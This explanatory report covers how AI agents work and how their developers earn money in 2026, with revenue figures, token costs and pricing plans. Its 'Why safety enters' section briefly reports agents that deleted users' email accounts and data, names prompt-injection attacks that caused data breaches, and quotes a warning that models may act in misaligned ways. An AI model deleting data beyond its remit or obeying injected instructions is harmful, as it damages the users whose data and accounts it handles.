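# AI agents as a business: revenue, competition and the pressure on safety

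## What AI agents are and how their developers are paid

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and using tools such as a web browser, a terminal (a window where programmers type commands) or a company's own software. The first agents to sell widely wrote and fixed computer programs; newer ones also work on spreadsheets, email and calendars. The leading agents come from frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable available. Anthropic sells Claude Code, OpenAI sells Codex and Google offers Antigravity. Much depends on whether people keep paying for such products. Anthropic alone has signed about $895 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

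### The agent loop

An ordinary program called the harness passes messages between the user, the model and the tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small job to explain how OpenAI's harness works. A user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness puts this request at the end of a longer text, the prompt. The prompt also lists the tools the model may call, names the folder it is working in, and sets out which files it may change and when it must ask permission. The harness then sends the prompt to the model.

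The model produces only text, so it can't open files itself. To read the README, it outputs a request to run a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's computer, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. With the README in the prompt, the model can output a request to edit the file, and then perhaps a request to run a command that checks the edit. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request, such as "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

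The agent's main output is the changed file rather than that message. A chatbot asked how to draw such a diagram calls the model once and returns an answer, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also check its own work and try again if a test fails. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The number of calls varies widely. Anthropic estimates in its developer documentation that a question about which files a folder contains takes two or three passes through the loop, while reorganising a program's login code and updating the tests can take dozens of tool calls. Bolin says a single request could lead to hundreds.

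### Why the loop uses so many tokens

Developers measure and bill model use in tokens, units of text that are each about three quarters of an English word. Codex sends the full history of a job with every request, so the model processes the early parts again at each step. Suppose the first request holds 10,000 tokens and each later request adds 2,000. The thirtieth request then sends 68,000 tokens, and all thirty together send 1.17 million. Doubling the number of requests to sixty raises the total to 4.14 million, about three and a half times as much.

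Caching removes much of this cost. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the server reuses its earlier computation, and the developer charges far less for those tokens. Bolin writes that with caching, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Cached tokens still count toward the total, though, and the totals are large. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software faults, four times each. Repairing a fault used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding conversation of several rounds.

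Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* gives much lower multiples, based on the company's own data from an earlier generation of models. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team of agents used about 15 times as many. The tasks probably explain most of the gap, because Bai and colleagues compared repairs that required searching whole code repositories with fairly short exchanges about code. The multiple varies with how long the job runs and what the agent reads, so no single figure is right.

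Using a thousand times as many tokens does not multiply the bill by a thousand, because a model's output costs more per token than cached text. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran 2,700 trials of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on five coding tasks. About 96% of the input came from the cache, and output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the cost. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that re-reading cached text was the largest expense for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so how the cost divides between output and cached text varies with the model and its prices.

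Agents are awkward to sell because nobody knows beforehand how much a task will cost. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent ran the same problem four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The expensive runs were no more accurate than mid-priced ones, and they tended to open and edit the same files repeatedly.

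### From chat subscriptions to agents

Until 2025 the frontier developers' main consumer product was a monthly subscription to a chatbot. That January OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser on a subscriber's behalf. Claude Code followed in February, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, and OpenAI responded with a command-line version of Codex in April and a cloud version in May. Growth sped up in early 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled in about a month and that the tokens it processed had risen fivefold. The typical user was therefore probably giving it more work as well. By then Anthropic had released Claude Cowork, an agent for office software, and Microsoft and Perplexity had launched general-purpose agents. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs Codex at OpenAI, told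 Kahn that "there's very little that is specific to coding" in Codex. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot, so that subscribers no longer had to choose between the two.

### Four ways to earn from an agent

The simplest method is metered use, in which the customer pays for each token, usually through an API, the interface by which other software calls the model. Anthropic's mid-range model, for instance, costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. The resulting consumption revenue rises and falls with the amount of work. The customer bears the risk that a run will be long and pays even if it fails, so an agent that repeats steps without making progress still earns its developer money, at least until the customer notices.

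A subscription moves that risk to the developer. The customer pays a fixed fee, such as $20 a month for Anthropic's Claude Pro plan, and uses the agent within the plan's limits. Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees suited chatbots because a typical user consumed a bounded and predictable number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents. Developers have responded with usage caps, more expensive plans for heavy users and charges for use beyond the cap. Many business contracts now combine a fee per employee with metered use.

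Commissions would come from sellers. If an agent books a $200 hotel room and the hotel pays the developer 5%, the developer earns $10, whether the booking took ten model calls or a hundred. Advertisers could also pay developers. OpenAI has tested advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT, while Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude. Commissions and advertising could both cover the cost of serving people who would never buy a subscription, but the developer would then be taking money from businesses whose interests may differ from the user's.

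Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from metered use and 21% from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's summary of the company's share prospectus.

### Terms for measuring the business

Companies and reporters describe this income with four measures that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue | Recent revenue scaled up to a year | Sales of $2 billion last month give a run rate of $24 billion |
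| Recognised revenue | Revenue recorded for a past period under accounting rules | A $1,200 annual plan sold on October 1 adds $300 to that calendar year |
| Operating margin | Operating profit as a share of revenue | Revenue of $100 million and operating costs of $90 million give 10% |
| Net revenue retention | What last year's customers pay now, as a percentage of what they paid then | Customers who paid $50 million then and $65 million now give 130% |

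Run rate projects annual revenue from recent sales, so in a fast-growing company it is far higher than the revenue recognised over the past year. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while its recognised revenue for that year was about $4.6 billion.

A company's run rate also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a Reuters columnist's account of Anthropic's method, which rests on one unnamed source. Anthropic reportedly multiplies 28 days of metered sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscription sales by 12, and adds the two. One month of unusually high metered use can therefore inflate the result. Willison also repeats an anonymous story about a business that spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month because it had set no limits for its staff. He points out that this spending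 alone comes to $6 billion when annualised. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) compares Anthropic with OpenAI but cautions that OpenAI may calculate its run rate differently.

Adjusted operating margin leaves out items such as pay in shares, which the plain version includes. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating margin was −3% plain and 15% adjusted, so a quoted margin is unclear unless it is labelled as one or the other.

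Net revenue retention leaves out new customers and counts those who have left as zero. Rijo reported that Anthropic's was about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that the customers of a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. That's strong evidence that buyers found more work for agents, but weaker evidence of loyalty, because a customer can spend nine times as much with one developer while trying out another.

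### What would make the revenue stable

For a company with decades of commitments, revenue from agents is stable if it recurs, holds up through price cuts and rival releases, and covers the cost of running the agents.

Recurring revenue comes in each month without a new sale. Subscriptions are designed to provide it, but metered revenue recurs only if customers keep using the service. In an interview with Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, described Anthropic's income as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Figures later published in Anthropic's prospectus support his description. At the end of September 2026, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to recognise, less than it had taken in over the previous three months.

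A customer who uses an agent every day may still switch to a different one next month. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Price cuts can also reduce revenue even when customers stay. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and total revenue grew only because increased use more than made up for them.

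The cost of serving is what a developer spends on computing to do its customers' work, excluding the training of future models. A developer can report an operating loss even though each customer brings in more than they cost to serve, or report fast growth while losing money on every heavy subscriber. Telling these cases apart requires cost figures that the companies mostly keep private.

### Why safety enters

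An agent may carry out a mistake before anyone sees it, whereas a chatbot's mistake takes effect only when a person acts on it. According to Kahn, some users of OpenClaw, a free harness that spread quickly in early 2026, reported that it had deleted email accounts and other data. Others suffered data breaches through prompt injection, an attack in which an agent wrongly follows instructions contained in text it reads. Long jobs add to the danger. Anthropic's engineers found that errors compound, because one failed step can send an agent down an entirely different path. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways," as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026).

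Most safeguards make agents less useful or reduce their developers' sales. Codex can restrict the folders that the agent may write to, cut off its network access and require it to ask before running certain commands. The agent does no work while it waits for approval, and it can't do some jobs without network access. Bolin notes that these restrictions cover only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that the user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own. Policing customers reduces sales more directly. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

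Sottiaux also sees a commercial case for caution. He told Kahn that if OpenAI can confine Codex properly and make it safe for people who aren't programmers, it could bring coding agents to "billions of users." That gives developers a reason to spend on safety, but mainly on the kinds that customers can see or would miss. Safeguards against rare failures, or against harm to people other than the customer, slow the agent down just as much and are much harder to sell.

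## How much revenue agents bring in now

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a large part of it probably came from agents. The share is uncertain because neither company reports agent revenue separately. Anthropic breaks down its revenue by how customers pay, and OpenAI by whether the customer is a business or a consumer. Agent revenue falls into both categories at each company.

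### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish accounts before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results on November 2 in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue for that quarter was $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

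The table compares Anthropic's quarterly revenue with OpenAI's. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from the 18% second-quarter growth reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |

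Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter. Its quarterly growth then slowed from 144% to 47%, or from $6.8 billion of added revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. The $600 million it lost to price cuts and discounts explains less than half of that $1.4 billion difference.

Anthropic's metered use brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and its subscriptions $6.9 billion, according to Sacra's summary. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports that metered use supplied 83% of revenue in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first half from the nine-month totals leaves about $13.2 billion of metered revenue and $3.7 billion of subscriptions for the third quarter, or 78% and 22%. Subscriptions' share of revenue has therefore risen slightly, even as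 agents spread. Price cuts may be part of the reason, because a lower token price immediately reduces metered revenue but doesn't change monthly fees.

The metered 79% is a poor measure of agent revenue. If an insurer pays Anthropic by the token to sort claims letters, with one model call for each letter, that income is metered even though no agent is involved. A programmer who runs Claude Code all day on a $200 monthly plan is using an agent, but the money counts as subscription revenue. The metered figure therefore includes some income that doesn't come from agents and misses some that does, and nobody outside the company knows how much of either.

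As GeekPark points out, the subscription figure also combines individual plans with the Team and Enterprise plans that businesses buy, and the prospectus gives no count of paying subscribers. Individual plans must bring in less than a fifth of first-half revenue, perhaps much less.

Nearly half of Anthropic's sales pass through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own cloud customers. GeekPark puts that share at about 11% in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48%, or about $7.8 billion, in the first half of 2026. Customers buy this way for convenience, since they may already have a contract and a security review with the cloud company. The sales channel doesn't show whether they use Claude to run agents, but it does affect how much revenue Anthropic reports, which became important in the October dispute over OpenAI's figures.

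### What Claude Code earns

Anthropic's prospectus presents Claude Code as the company's most concrete example of autonomous AI work. It also offers some evidence that the product makes people spend more. According to GeekPark, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of Enterprise users of Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or close to $1,500 a month.

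This comparison sets the heaviest users in one group against the average user in another, so it exaggerates the difference Claude Code makes. A fair test would need the average for all Claude Code users. Even then, programmers with large projects might have spent heavily on any version of Claude. The figures do show that a small number of people with agents can outspend a large number without them, as one would expect from the token counts.

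Published revenue figures for Claude Code are older and less reliable. inter.capital, an investment website, puts its run rate at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Mentat (2026), an unsigned web page, adds that the February figure was a sixth of Anthropic's total and that more than half of Claude Code's revenue came from businesses. If Claude Code had kept its one-sixth share, it would have earned about $2.8 billion in the third quarter. But Anthropic's revenue has multiplied since February, and Claude Code's share could easily have risen or fallen. The estimate also leaves out Claude Cowork and the agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models.

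Anthropic's subscriptions also help it sell agent work that is billed by usage. The prospectus describes how software developers and other professionals try Claude on their own and then persuade their employers to adopt it. A programmer might start with a $20 plan and recommend Claude Code to a manager, and the company might end up paying by the token for several hundred employees to use it. More than 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year before. The prospectus warns that individual users may not keep bringing in their employers, and that rivals with stronger consumer products could win those users over. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep serving people who bring in little money directly.

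### OpenAI's revenue and the growth of Codex

OpenAI doesn't yet publish accounts. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on a person familiar with what the company had told investors. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, then gave the same $10 billion figure publicly, as 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. The figure is therefore fairly reliable, though less reliable than one in a prospectus, where a false statement exposes the company to lawsuits.

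Friar also said that enterprise revenue had doubled in a quarter, that consumer revenue had grown by 20%, and that each now supplied about half of the total. The growth rates are consistent with that even split. If enterprise revenue was about $2.5 billion in the second quarter and consumer revenue about $4.2 billion, they would have grown to roughly $4.9 billion and $5.1 billion.

A few days earlier, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that most of the company's current revenue came from business customers, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). This goes slightly further than Friar's statement, but they can both be right. Enterprise revenue was growing much faster than consumer revenue, so it could have made up half of revenue for the whole quarter and well over half by the end of the quarter.

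OpenAI's executives attribute much of its enterprise growth to agents. Friar named coding products, cybersecurity products and Dots, the company's platform for business agents, as the main causes. She said sales to small and medium-sized businesses had grown more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined. 孙 (2026) reported in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* that the company has put more resources into Codex and dropped other projects, including a video app. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026) describes Codex as a central part of the sales effort against Anthropic.

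None of this gives a revenue figure for Codex. It had already passed 1.6 million weekly users early in the year, but a company may spend thousands of dollars on one user, while another may be trying the agent on a plan bought for something else. Executives raising money also have strong reason to stress the products that investors find most exciting. Some of the growth came from products other than agents, and 孙 notes that demand for OpenAI's image models helped its API sales.

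The consumer half also includes some agent revenue, since an individual programmer who subscribes to use Codex would presumably count as a consumer. But most of it looks like chatbot income. About 100 million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, and consumer revenue of $5.1 billion, even including advertising, comes to less than $20 a month for each paying user. An Anthropic customer in the top 5% of Claude Code users brings in as much as at least 75 of those paying users.

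That gap supports Willison's argument earlier in the year, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*. He observed that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February but only 50 million consumer subscribers, so its popularity had been hard to turn into revenue. He thought Claude Code, Cowork and Codex were the first products that businesses would buy in large amounts at full API prices. The third-quarter results mostly support his view, but the chatbot has done better than he suggested, with roughly twice as many paying users as in February if OpenAI counts them the same way.

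### The dispute over OpenAI's run rate

In October 2026, a $20 billion disagreement over OpenAI's run rate showed how little outsiders knew about its revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, sets out the sequence:

- **Mid-August:** Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion.
- **September 29:** Axios reported that it was nearing $70 billion, and other outlets repeated the figure.
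- **October 8:** The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was approaching $50 billion at the end of September.
- **October 9:** Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year, mostly through growth in its enterprise business.

Reporters disagree about where the $70 billion came from. The Reuters story *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, published by KSL, states that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors trying to compare the company with Anthropic, and a source told CNN that the number had not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to a single unnamed investor, who made the estimate after Friar said that the run rate had grown by 70% between the end of June and the end of September.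 All of these accounts rest on anonymous sources, and they don't establish whether OpenAI misled investors or an investor misled reporters. The Information did report, however, that OpenAI had not disputed the higher figure.

Most of the explanations involve a difference in accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Investors who wanted to compare the two companies added partners' sales to OpenAI's total. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's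 annualized revenue is much lower*, puts the result at $68 billion, compared with $50 billion under OpenAI's own method.

The investor may also have made a simpler mistake. Applying Friar's 70% growth to the $40 billion reported in August gives exactly $68 billion. If the investor did this, they counted the growth of July and early August twice, because the August figure already included it. No reporter has confirmed this, and the match could be a coincidence. The August figure was also flawed because it included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

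The quarterly results published in November show that, under OpenAI's own accounting method, its run rate can't have been $70 billion. If a run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, $70 billion requires $5.8 billion in September alone. That would leave $4.2 billion for July and August together, which is less per month than OpenAI averaged in the second quarter. A run rate of $50 billion requires about $4.2 billion in September and leaves $2.9 billion for each of the other two months, which fits a company growing quickly.

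The accounting difference probably doesn't change which company is bigger. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If those partners handled 48% of third-quarter sales, subtracting their cut would lower Anthropic's revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.7 billion and its lead over OpenAI from $7 billion to about $6 billion. Raising OpenAI's $10 billion in proportion to the investors' adjustment instead would bring it to about $14 billion and reduce Anthropic's lead to about $3 billion.

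The news also hurt other companies' shares. On October 8, according to Wheatley, the Nasdaq fell 1.25%, its worst day since mid-August. Oracle, which has large contracts to supply OpenAI with computing, lost 5.5%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost 8%. OpenAI's actual sales had not changed that day, but investors had been judging demand for AI by a number that neither accountants nor regulators define. Wheatley notes that many of them already doubted whether demand could justify the companies' valuations.

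### The November share sale

Anthropic went ahead with its listing six weeks later. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 18 that it had priced its shares at $83 each, with trading on the Nasdaq to start the next day. The sale covered 980 million shares, worth $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that was for the company, before the banks' fees, and the rest was for existing shareholders. The banks also received a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the same price.

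Shortly before the sale, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is about 40 times the revenue it recognised in the year to September, but only about 18 times the $80 billion run rate that Sacra estimates for the end of October. The company therefore looks much cheaper to an investor who trusts the run rate than to one who looks only at past sales, but the run rate is a good guide only if agent use stays at October's level.

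Anthropic's listing should make its revenue easier to track, because US rules require public companies to file quarterly accounts. OpenAI has put off listing until at least 2027. Until then, the public will learn about its revenue mainly from leaks and interviews, and comparisons between the two companies will remain uneven.

### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft sell their own agents and resell other developers' models, but neither reports agent revenue separately. Google's most prominent figure is the number of monthly users of its Gemini app, which passed a billion in August 2026, according to Sacra. That count includes people who pay nothing and people who only chat, so it indicates how many potential customers Google could reach with an agent but is almost no help in estimating how many pay for one.

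The cloud companies' income from reselling Claude is a little easier to estimate. If the 16% fee applied throughout the first half of 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft together kept about $1.25 billion of what their customers spent on Claude. Anthropic has not published how that sum was split. It covers every use of Claude, including both an insurer's claims letters and Claude Code.

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to customers of Azure, its cloud service, and in about April it stopped sharing that revenue with OpenAI. Some of the $18–20 billion that investors added to OpenAI's run rate is therefore probably spending on Azure. If so, part of what businesses pay for agents built on OpenAI's models appears in Microsoft's cloud revenue, where nobody can separate it from storage and databases. Friar wants to sell through other cloud companies too. She said that Anthropic's success had shown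 her how powerful such deals could be, and that the Microsoft contract had held OpenAI back. More such deals would raise sales, but OpenAI's reported revenue would then include an even smaller share of what customers spend on its models.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Outside data doesn't show how much revenue agents bring in. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses. They showed Anthropic passing OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April. Ramp's figures come from actual payments, which is an advantage over surveys. But a customer count treats a firm with one $20 subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, and Ramp's clients may not be typical.

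OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, counts tokens instead. In one week of August, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third there and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ninth, Sacra reports. Prices can explain why this ranking differs from Ramp's, since a cheap model can process far more tokens than an expensive one and still bring in less revenue. OpenRouter warns that token volume does not directly correspond to spending. Many large customers also buy straight from the developer, so they do not appear in OpenRouter's data.

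By a rough estimate, agents brought in between $2.8 billion and $18 billion in the third quarter. The low figure assumes that Claude Code kept its February share of Anthropic's revenue and that no other agent earned anything. The high figure includes all of Anthropic's metered revenue and all of OpenAI's enterprise revenue. It isn't a strict maximum, because it leaves out revenue from subscribers who pay mainly for Claude Code or Codex.

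Anthropic's agent revenue is probably well above the low end of the range. Agents use so many more tokens than chatbots that a few users can account for most of a metered bill, and the heavy spending by some Claude Code users is consistent with that. But a bank or a search company can also run up an enormous bill without agents, by sending millions of documents through a model one at a time, and Anthropic's published figures don't separate such work from agents. The case is weaker for OpenAI because the evidence is mainly executives' explanations and an enterprise total that also includes ordinary ChatGPT accounts for office workers.

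## How agent work is priced

An agent's bill is the sum of many small charges. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout. The agent calls the model 40 times, and the model reads an average of 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000 per call, for a total of 2 million read and 40,000 written. At $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output, the reading costs $8.00 and the writing $0.80, so the total bill is $8.80.

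### From one task to a bill

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists those rates for Claude Opus 5.5, its model for long coding jobs. Few customers would pay the full $8.80, because most of what the agent sends is text it has sent before. If 90% of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, the bill falls to $2.32: $0.72 for cached text, $0.80 for new text and $0.80 for output. Anthropic usually charges a tenth for cached text, but on Opus 5.5 it charges a twentieth, or $0.20 per million tokens, which lowers the bill to $1.96.

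Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to keep text in the cache for five minutes and twice the input price to keep it for an hour. If the agent saves all its new text for five minutes, the fix costs $2.16. But if the programmer takes ten minutes to approve a command, the saved text expires and the next call has to process all 50,000 tokens again, so its input costs about 25 cents instead of 3.

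The table gives the price of the same job on five models, excluding any charge for saving text. The GPT prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and the Fable prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | Job with no cache | Job with 90% cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $17.60 | $3.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $17.60 | $3.92 |
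| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $8.80 | $1.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $4.40 | $1.16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $4.40 | $0.98 |

Fable 5.2 and Astra have the same headline prices, but cached text costs twice as much on Astra, so this job costs 10% more there. Headline prices are therefore a poor guide to what an agent will cost. The table also uses the same 40 calls for every model, but a stronger model might fix the fault in 20, and a weaker one might take 80 or fail.

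The price also depends on speed. Anthropic charges double the standard price for a faster version of Opus 5.5 and half for work that can wait in a batch. OpenAI takes 30% off some requests if the customer will wait up to two hours, and 40% off for up to eight. These discounts suit a company sorting a million documents better than one running an agent, because each call an agent makes depends on the result of the one before. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount on agents it hosts.

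Tools add smaller charges. A web search costs one cent at either company, plus the tokens in the results. Anthropic's browser tools add about 6,600 tokens of instructions to every request, or 264,000 over 40 requests. Those tokens cost about $1.06 at the full input price and 5 cents when read from the cache.

### Why flat fees attract heavy users

A $20 monthly fee covers eight of these fixes at $2.32 each, or nine at $2.16. A busy programmer could get through that many in two days. Someone who ran five every working day would use about $216 worth of tokens a month. These figures are based on selling prices, so they measure what a subscriber saves by not paying per token, though serving the work may cost the AI developer less.

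Flat fees depend on light users paying for heavy ones. If ten subscribers each pay $20 a month for unlimited use, and nine of them run two fixes a month while the tenth runs 100, the developer collects $200 and the subscribers use about $255 worth of tokens. Raising the fee to $26 would close the gap, but the nine light users would then be paying $26 for about $4 worth of work, and some would leave. The heavy user would still have a bargain and stay, so the average cost per subscriber would go up and the fee would have to rise again. Economists call this adverse selection, and insurers have the same problem when a policy appeals most to people who expect to claim.

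Agents make this problem worse than it was with chatbots, because a subscriber can leave several of them working overnight.

The gap between fees and token prices was wider in 2025. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most expensive model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At those prices, the checkout fix would have cost $8.70 even with 90% of its input cached, so $20 would have paid for two such fixes.

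### Limits, larger plans and seat fees

No developer could offer unlimited use of Opus 4 for $20, so Anthropic's plans have five-hour and weekly limits. The five-hour limit spreads demand through the day, and the weekly limit caps each subscriber's total use. The $100 plan allows five times as much use as the $20 Pro plan over both periods, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. The $200 Ultra plan allows ten times as much a week, according to Anthropic's comparison of its plans.

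Measured by weekly limits, the bigger plans offer no discount, because all three plans cost $20 for each Pro-sized allowance. The bigger plans have other benefits, such as priority at busy times and being able to spend half the weekly allowance on Fable, which Pro subscribers can use only by paying extra. Ultra was previously called Max 20x, a name that could easily have misled buyers. When Anthropic renamed the plan in October 2026, it left the weekly allowance unchanged and dropped the five-hour limit for verified accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

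Anthropic describes these limits as multiples of the Pro plan. How quickly a subscriber reaches one depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the size of the files. The company also reserves the right to add limits. A subscriber therefore can't work out the price of a task in advance, and Anthropic could reduce what a plan includes without changing the fee.

Anthropic subscribers who reach a limit can wait for it to reset or buy usage credits, which let them continue at standard API rates. The heavy user in the example above would pay $20 for the work included in the plan and API rates for anything beyond it, so light users would no longer have to cover the difference.

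Large companies get almost no prepaid usage. Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 per seat per month, with at least 20 seats, and charges for all use at API rates. An office worker who uses $4 worth of tokens costs the employer $24 a month, and the programmer with 100 fixes costs $236. Anthropic collects at least $400 a month from each customer on this plan even if nobody uses Claude. Heavy use poses little financial risk to Anthropic because the employer pays for it, and some employers have been shocked by their bills. Smaller businesses can choose the Team plan, which costs $20 to $125 per seat per month and has usage limits like those of the individual plans.

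### Cursor and GitHub Copilot move to credits

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, faced the flat-fee problem early. It used other developers' models and had to pay them for the tokens its subscribers used. In June 2025 it introduced an Ultra plan, which cost $200 a month and allowed 20 times as much use as its Pro plan. Cursor said that heavy users had asked for more predictable pricing than metering, and that long-term agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had made the plan possible.

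Cursor changed its Pro plan in the same week. Pro had allowed 500 requests. Counting requests made sense when each one produced one answer, but not when a single request could set off dozens of model calls. The forum announcement called the new version "unlimited-with-rate-limits", but Truell, who runs Cursor, promised in a post at least $20 worth of model use a month at API prices, with unlimited use only of a setting called Auto. For someone who chose Opus 4, that $20 could have covered about two checkout fixes.

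Customers found this confusing. In the forum thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, one customer couldn't tell whether $200 would buy a month of uninterrupted work with the best model. That customer had already moved to Claude Code's $200 plan and had lost some trust in Cursor over its handling of prices. A reply in another thread, *Clarification on ultra limit*, finally gave the allowance in dollars, as $400 worth of model use plus a bonus. People who post on a company's forum are often annoyed, so these threads don't show how many customers left.

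GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft, measured usage in requests until June 2026. Neowin's *It's official* reports that Copilot use grew so fast that Microsoft temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to the individual plans. On June 1, GitHub (2026) moved every Copilot plan to credits, which customers spend at each model's API rates. The monthly fees stayed at $10 for Pro, $39 for Pro+, $19 per user for Business and $39 per user for Enterprise. The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026* reports that each plan included credits equal to its fee, so a $10 subscription bought $10 worth of tokens, plus code completions, which use no credits. In its announcement, GitHub called the change "an important step toward a sustainable, reliable Copilot business".

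Many subscribers were angry. *Combien coûte l'IA ?*, an article on the French developer site Developpez, reports that some had used up a month's credits in a day. This is plausible, since $10 pays for only four fixes at $2.16 each. For a year or more, someone else had paid for much of the work subscribers received, so their anger doesn't necessarily mean they were now paying more than it was worth.

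GitHub then treated individuals and businesses differently. By late August, ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* listed $70 of credits for the $39 Pro+ plan and $200 for a new $100 plan called Max, although new customers still couldn't sign up for either. Businesses had started with a temporary bonus, which ended on August 31. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) calculates that the allowance fell from $30 to $19 per user on the Business plan and from $70 to $39 on Enterprise. For the same fee, a Business user's credits now covered eight checkout fixes instead of 13.

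On September 1, GitHub (2026) reopened sign-ups to new business customers who pay by card or PayPal, but with stricter vetting and a requirement to pay for each seat in advance. Existing customers who pay this way had to start paying in advance in October. GitHub said it made the changes to keep the service reliable. Advance payment also protects it from customers who run agents for a month and never pay, which would cost it much more than an unpaid subscription to ordinary software.

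### Agents that run without a person

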